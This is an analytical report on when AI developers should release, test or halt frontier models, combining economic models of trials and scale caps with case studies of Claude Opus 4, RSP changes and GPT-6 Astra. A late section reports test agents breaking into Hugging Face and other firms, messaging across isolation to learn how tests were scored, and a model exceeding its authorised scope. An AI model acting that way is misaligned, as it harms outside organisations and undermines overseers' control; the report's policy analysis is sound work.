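In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, which has not been peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask how a regulator should handle a developer that is more optimistic than the regulator about the risks. The developer can release a model to everyone at once or first run a beta test with a limited number of users. After the test, the developer decides whether to release the model widely or withdraw it, but considers only its own share of the harm.

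Guerreiro and colleagues assume that small tests are informative for their size. If a test of 10,000 users were certain to produce information, one version of their formula would give a test of 100 users a 10% chance and a test of 2,500 users a 50% chance. In Gans's model, the same tests would have chances of 1% and 25%. Because the first few users provide so much information, Guerreiro and colleagues find that some testing is worthwhile even when the immediate expected harm exceeds the benefit. The best test is smaller when the expected net harm per user is greater. In the version above, doubling that harm relative to the value of the information would cut the best test to a quarter of its size.

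Left alone, the developer tests on too many users, and at intermediate levels of risk, it releases a model that the regulator would withdraw. Making the developer pay for the harm doesn't fix this, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. Taxing the expected harm in advance works only if the regulator knows how optimistic the developer is, and the developer has a reason to pretend to be pessimistic to lower the tax.

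The paper's solution has two stages. If the risk is low, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise, it caps the number of users, then decides after the test whether to allow wider release or order a withdrawal. Economists' advice on this question is still changing. The first version of the paper, from Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and favoured combining tests with liability.

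A permanent release removes the second stage. Guerreiro and colleagues represent this by giving the second period no weight, so a test has no value and the regulator allows any model whose expected benefits exceed its expected harm. In Gans's permanent case, however, a planner who has allowed a few uses can still decide whether to allow more. That better describes a technology that spreads gradually, such as AI in schools. The rule from Guerreiro and colleagues is closer to the truth for a model that anyone can copy after the first release.

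### A limit on speed

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a company that can learn about a technology by scaling it up or by waiting at its current scale. What it learns one way can change how it interprets what it learns the other way. Scaling up is irreversible. The company gains more than society if the technology turns out well, or loses less if it turns out badly. The regulator doesn't know how large these differences are or exactly how the company learns.

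According to the paper, the policy that gives the regulator the best worst-case result is a cap on the technology's scale, which the regulator adjusts as new evidence arrives. The regulator sets each cap at the scale where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself, and lets the company choose any scale below the cap.

If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, it will scale up to the cap, and the regulator gets the result it would have chosen. If the company knows more and stays below the cap, it has seen something worrying or expects to learn something by waiting. The company is more eager to scale up than the regulator, so a reason strong enough to hold the company back is also strong enough for the regulator.

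Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a cap is the only policy with this worst-case guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. A cap therefore avoids the problem in Henry and Ottaviani's model, which arose because the gatekeeper could not commit to a policy.

The paper establishes the form of the rule, but to know where to stop, the regulator still needs a prior, a loss ratio and some idea of how quickly evidence will arrive. The proof also assumes that the company learns at least as much as the regulator. This is likely when a developer monitors its own hosted service, but less likely once outsiders run the model on their own machines.

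Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a technology that becomes safer as people work on its risks, where that work is harder at larger scale. Waiting then has value even if nobody learns anything about the danger, and a cap is still the best policy in the worst case. Some developers argue for going slowly on these grounds, as do people who want time to strengthen defences against misuse.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think past experience favors early use. Writing in June 2026, they think the 2023 open letter was premature in calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, because more powerful systems had since caused no significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. That record is more informative about common harms than about rare ones.

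### Which releases can be undone

The value of early release depends on whether the developer can see what the model does in use and stop it in time. Some types of release allow this better than others.

| Type of release | Can the developer stop it? | What use can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes, unless somebody steals the model | Failures in real work, but little about how outsiders would misuse it |
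| Hosted access for vetted users | Yes | Failures across more kinds of work, and some misuse |
| Hosted access for everyone, with monitoring | Yes, but customers depend on it by then | Failures, and any misuse that the monitoring catches |
| Open weights | No | Only what outsiders discover and report |

Public hosted access is closest to Gans's reversible case. The operator can monitor traffic for signs of trouble and shut the service off, although it can't take back answers that users have already received. If a dangerous answer is enough to let someone build a weapon, the release becomes irreversible once the model gives that answer. Shutting off access does more to stop an attacker who needs the model throughout a long hacking campaign.

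Vetted access resembles the beta test that Guerreiro and colleagues describe. They cite as an example Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, in which the company restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model. They interpret the restriction as a way to learn about the model's risks before wider deployment. When they first presented their paper, they say, many people thought it implausible that a company would do this.

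Open-weight release fails both conditions, because the developer cannot withdraw the model and sees little of how people use it. Gans's argument for early adoption therefore doesn't apply. A cap on scale doesn't help either, since copies can spread without the developer's involvement. But a developer that plans to release a model's weights can first offer the model as a hosted service and learn from its use while withdrawal is still possible. This won't show the developer what users could do by modifying the model.

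Developers can interrupt access after launch, as OpenAI did with its long-task model. A suspension of about 18 days also followed the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If a model has a useful life of 26 weeks, as in the earlier example, an 18-day suspension loses about a tenth of its benefit, so a temporary halt after launch can sacrifice fairly little. The Fable 5 suspension supports early release only if it was prompted by something people learned from using the model. If a test result or an outside order could have prompted it before launch, waiting would have taught as much.

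### Harms that a small release would miss

The economic models are weakest on rare harms. In the earlier example of 500 would-be attackers, a release to 1% of users reached five of them and had a 4.9% chance of causing the catastrophe. If nothing happened, the probability that the model is dangerous would fall only from 5% to 4.8%. A bad result would show that the model is dangerous, but only after the catastrophe had happened.

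A gatekeeper who overestimates what a trial can reveal may also be worse off than one who runs no trial. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a wider release would bring the second-period benefit of 9 if it is safe or harm of 100 if it is dangerous. Release is then worthwhile only if the probability of danger is below 8.3%, so a gatekeeper without a trial would hold the model. If the gatekeeper thinks the trial had a 50% chance of exposing a dangerous model, an uneventful trial lowers the probability of danger to 5.3%, and they release it. If the trial's actual chance of exposing a dangerous model was 4.9%, the probability of danger is still 9.6%, and the model should stay on hold.

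Monitoring can make a small release much more informative. Most attackers in the example fail, but a monitor may detect the model giving them dangerous help long before anyone succeeds. If a dangerous model gives such help to every attacker and the monitor detects half of these cases, a release that includes five attackers has a 97% chance of exposing the model. The value of a trial therefore depends on how many warning signs it is likely to produce for each catastrophe it risks.

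A trial limited to trusted organisations is safer because few attackers can take part, but for the same reason it reveals little about attackers. It can still show how the model fails by accident or how useful it is for finding security flaws. To learn about misuse, the developer can hire red teams to play the attackers, but that is closer to laboratory testing, and it depends on the red team being as inventive as real attackers.

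Other harms appear only when many people use a model. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in the short term but changes behaviour more widely after deployment. A trial with a few thousand users would not show this. These harms are a good reason for wide release with monitoring if they build up slowly and the developer can reverse them, but a reason to wait if nobody can remove the technology once people depend on it, as Acemoglu and Lensman fear for language models in secondary schools.

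Companies that adopt AI face a similar problem on a smaller scale. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a paper from a venture capital firm, compares deploying a system, running a pilot and waiting. A pilot is better than waiting only when what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs, and advice to start small is incomplete unless the lessons carry over to the full system. The paper counts only the company's own gains and losses. At a deployment gate, the comparison also has to include harm to people who never agreed to take part in the pilot.

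## What developers did with ambiguous results, and what it cost

Supporters of halting and of proceeding also disagree about how large D and H are in practice. Frontier developers have acted on ambiguous results several times, and their decisions are the only direct evidence of the resulting losses. The companies usually explain what they decided but seldom estimate those losses.

### Claude Opus 4

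In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether its ordinary safeguards were enough for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped those measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed the ASL-3 measures if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

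Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a trial of this kind of help. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. The internet-only group averaged 25%. The group using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the internet-only score, and the group using Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, averaged 42%, or 1.70 times that score.

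Anthropic concluded that a multiple of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's measured multiple was below 2.8, so a gatekeeper who looked only at the averages would have cleared the model. However, each of the two averages had a margin of ±13 points, and Anthropic did not state what the margin measured. The next table shows the probability that the true multiple was above each bound, assuming normally distributed errors and no other information about the scores.

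| What the margin of 13 points measures | Chance the true multiple is above 2.8 | Chance it is above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread among participants, with nine in each group | 29% | 0.3% |
| 95% interval for the group's average | 36% | 3% |
| One standard error of the group's average | 41% | 15% |

If the margin is a 95% interval, the interval for the multiple runs from about 1.6 to 5.4, which includes both bounds. Sonnet 4 then has about a 7% chance of being above 2.8. The uncertainty is mainly due to the small groups. Most of it comes from the control group, because changing a score of 25% by a few points changes the multiple a lot.

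Ho and Berg complained that Anthropic explained neither the bounds nor the rubric. They also pointed out that five times a control score of 25% would be 125%. If the scale stops at 100%, the highest possible multiple was 4. Anthropic's alternative upper bound, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would have required a score of 105% if it means a gain of 80 points. With that control group, the trial could therefore clear the model or be inconclusive, but it could not show significant added risk.

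Other tests of Opus 4 gave conflicting results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic took a score below 50% to rule out the capability, a score above 80% to confirm it, and anything in between to call for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it did better than experts on 17, below the 27 that would have raised concern. Deloitte's specialists thought the model substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant's plan in the trial also contained a critical failure.

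Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, so it released Opus 4 with those safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action". The default was therefore to halt release with ordinary safeguards but allow it with stronger ones. Sonnet 4 kept the ordinary safeguards even though its virology scores of 55% and 63.5% were also between the two limits. Anthropic noted that these scores were below the level that would confirm the capability, so it applied a different burden of proof to each model on that test. Sonnet 4's weaker results elsewhere may justify the difference, but the "cannot rule out" standard evidently left much to the company's judgement.

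The cost seems to have been modest. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", but gave no figure. When the company reran its biology prompts with the safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful response.

If the safeguards removed only half of the harm and 2% of the benefit, adding them would be better than an ordinary release whenever the probability of danger was above 3.8% at L = 1, or above 0.04% at L = 100. Almost anyone in the dispute over defaults could accept adding safeguards on those terms. A complete halt would have been better than releasing with safeguards above 1.9% at L = 100, but only above 66% at L = 1. The decision on Opus 4 is good evidence for adding safeguards that sacrifice little benefit, but weak evidence on whether to halt or proceed when no such safeguards exist.

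The release also showed that a developer can change the rules for a gate before reaching it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The policy in force when it released Opus 4 described the ASL-4 capabilities in general terms but lacked the detailed warning tests included in the original promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that it had published the later changes.

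### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the new version dropped the earlier versions' promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

Anthropic wrote that capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Results that arrive after a model has been superseded come too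 late for that model's deployment gate, although they can improve the prior for the next one.

Anthropic's two other reasons were that governments had shown little interest in safety rules and that a single company might find the safeguards for higher levels impossible to build. The research institute RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. It admitted that its own uncertainty about whether it had crossed one made "a weak external case" for joint action. A company that halts alone on an ambiguous result therefore bears all the losses from halting and may not persuade anyone else to act.

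Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some hard commitments with public goals and requires risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Under its new terms on competitors, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a rival had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. This makes the displacement argument part of the policy. If several companies adopted the same terms, a release by the least cautious one would free the others to follow.

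Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The thresholds have kept changing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it broke the old promise. But he thought people had relied on that promise, and that breaking it would make future agreements between companies and governments harder. In a second post, he called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change at Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

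The change is evidence against relying on a company's own halt default when the stakes are highest. Anthropic withdrew the promise after about two and a half years because it expected that keeping it would soon require a large sacrifice. A regulator's rule would not depend on the company's view of that sacrifice, but it would still have to deal with ambiguous results.

### OpenAI's two precautions and one refusal

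OpenAI faced a similar result in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses the web and carries out tasks on its own computer. OpenAI's safety framework rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so, but it treated the agent as High, switched on the corresponding safeguards, and released it. The main drawback is that stricter filters block legitimate biology questions, which are hard to count.

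On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework, for hacking ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. It rated the model Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities.

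Astra spent 25 days in the middle range before further evidence showed that the worry was justified. This supports continued testing, since the delay was short and the answer affected who received which version. Even after a clear finding of dangerous capability, OpenAI chose a limited release over a halt, evidently because it judged that its limits removed enough of the harm.

In September, however, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, and the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

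This was closer to a plain failure than to an ambiguous result. The tests detected the fault they were designed to detect, and the open question was how much harm it would do. A supporter of either default could have held the model back, so the case provides little evidence about how to handle results in the middle range.

The two Astra decisions suggest when limited release works. Astra's danger came mainly from what a malicious user could ask it to do, and a developer can reduce that danger by choosing its users and filtering their requests. Vetting customers does little to stop a model from going beyond its instructions, because the model can do so even when a trusted customer makes an innocent request.

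### Three delays at once

In late November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, the company he runs, was slowing down. Press accounts disagreed about what it had delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported a six-week delay to the release of a model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported a six-week delay to pretraining, the first stage of building a model.

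The passages reporters quoted from the essay support the second account. Amodei moved the start of pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Separately, he paused the general release of new frontier models, with no fixed end date, until Anthropic had improved its misuse classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests. He also limited the use of one frontier model inside the company while testing continued. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* also describes the release and pretraining delays as separate steps.

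Only the release pause was a response to a test result. Anthropic found that its classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required, and it applied its rule of keeping such models off general release until the safeguards met that standard. In 2025, it could release Opus 4 because the safeguards worked. This time, release with adequate safeguards was not an option, and Anthropic chose to hold back, as the expected-loss rule recommends when L is large and safeguards would leave much of the harm in place.

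The pretraining delay did not follow any incident. Amodei wrote in the essay that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher safety standard, and that it could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller research projects continued, and the company moved well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the Tech Trenches blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The blogger still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company's stock-market prospectus, filed in October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts a larger promise, that Anthropic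 would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He sees no explanation of how Amodei would discover that in time.

### What the delays cost

The oldest case has the clearest cost estimate. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training its first Claude model and held it back for more safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

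Most of that loss was probably not a loss to society, since users soon had a similar product and the money went to a competitor. H may therefore have been a small part of what Anthropic lost. The benefit to society was also doubtful, because Amodei had wanted to avoid starting a race to build more powerful systems and a race began anyway.

Anthropic held back a much stronger model, Claude Mythos, from February to June 2026. In a post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. Fable 5 led every major benchmark at the time, according to The Next Web, so Anthropic had lost only part of its lead through four months of caution.

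Amodei calls the six-week pretraining delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, or between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Each week of delay may also postpone more progress than it used to. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now postpones as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

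WSOC-TV reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is poor evidence that the delay cost the company nothing, because index funds had to buy the newly listed stock at that day's close. Anthropic also had other products to sell, including the updated Fable and Mythos models it had launched on 9 November.

The evidence on the cost of proceeding is mostly forecasts. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he estimated that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of badly behaved AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

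These figures allow a very rough estimate of L. If a wrong release did $300 billion of damage and a needless halt cost $3 billion, L would be 100. But D is an average, so if only one dangerous model in ten caused such damage, D would be $30 billion and L would be 10. That is barely above 9, the value at which the two defaults are equally good in the running example. If rivals gained nine tenths of what the developer lost, society's H would be $0.3 billion and L would be 100 again.

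Both estimates are weak. The damage estimate comes from an executive who was arguing for a slowdown, and it excludes deaths. The cost estimate is a magazine's view of one unusual moment, when the chatbot market was just opening. Still, L varies by a factor of ten depending on questions that companies could partly answer from their own sales records and incident reports.

### Harm from models that nobody had released

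The incidents that pushed companies to slow down in 2026 mostly happened before release. The most serious began in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

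KTVU lists similar incidents at other developers.

| Developer | Reported in 2026 | What happened during testing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Claude hacked three organisations, which staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | 5 August | Muse hacked a company after a configuration error gave it internet access |
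| Google | 18 September | Gemini had hacked three companies in May, using passwords that it guessed or found in public |

KTVU mentions no deaths or large financial losses in these cases, but the cases do show that a release gate can leave much of D unaffected.

The tests themselves can raise the risk, because a model running without its safeguards is in some ways more dangerous than the version customers would get. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were deliberately run without their normal hacking safeguards so that evaluators could see what the models could do. In one case, an outside evaluator's test environment had internet access by mistake.

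The expected harm from a test should be subtracted from its value. In the running example at L = 100, one test is worth 0.24 before this subtraction. Suppose a dangerous model that would otherwise have stayed on hold has a chance e of doing its full harm during the test. The expected harm is then 0.10 × e × 100, or 10e, so the test is not worth running if e is above 2.4%. Secure test environments matter more as L grows, and anyone who supports testing before deciding has to show that the testing is safe.

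After these incidents, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Axios reported that Anthropic also moved teams to security work and let them return only after they met set criteria. Such pauses address the risk that a release gate misses, but developers lose research as well as sales.

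Supporters of a halt default can point out that models from four developers broke into real organisations, so the prior probability of danger is not negligible. Supporters of a proceed default can answer that the models had no safeguards in some of these tests, and that a halt at release would have prevented none of the break-ins. The point about release is correct but gives little support to a proceed default, because developers choose where to put the gate, and a halt default could also apply before testing with internet access.

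### No verdict on the halted models

None of these cases shows whether a model that a company held back was safe. If a developer releases a dangerous model, the harm may eventually reveal the mistake, but if it holds a model back, it sees no harm whether the model was safe or dangerous.

Releasing a model with safeguards also hides whether it would have been dangerous without them. If nobody has used Opus 4 to make a weapon, that could be because the model could not help, because the safeguards worked, or because nobody capable tried. The closest thing to a later check on that generation is the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, in which novices with AI help did no better than those without, but the trial was too small to settle the question.

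A rival's release can sometimes help test whether a halt was needed. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after Anthropic held Claude back, and the release caused no catastrophe. If the two models were as similar as they seemed, Claude was probably acceptable too, which would make the halt needless in the sense used here. The comparison is weaker for recent models, whose developers use different safeguards and may not notice the same misuse.

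The record also over-represents companies that test more, because a developer that runs few tests will seldom have an ambiguous result to report. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found no published ones from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Companies can also be slow to report what they find. Google disclosed its May break-ins in September, after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*.

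Even a complete record would contain few cases. In this report, developers took precautions with three models, Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-6 Astra, because they could not rule out a dangerous capability, which was later confirmed only in Astra. If the other two were below their thresholds, the rate of dangerous models would be one in three, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 91%. Developers could narrow that range by running newer tests on the models they once restricted and publishing the results, since they still have the models and have less commercial reason for secrecy as the models age.
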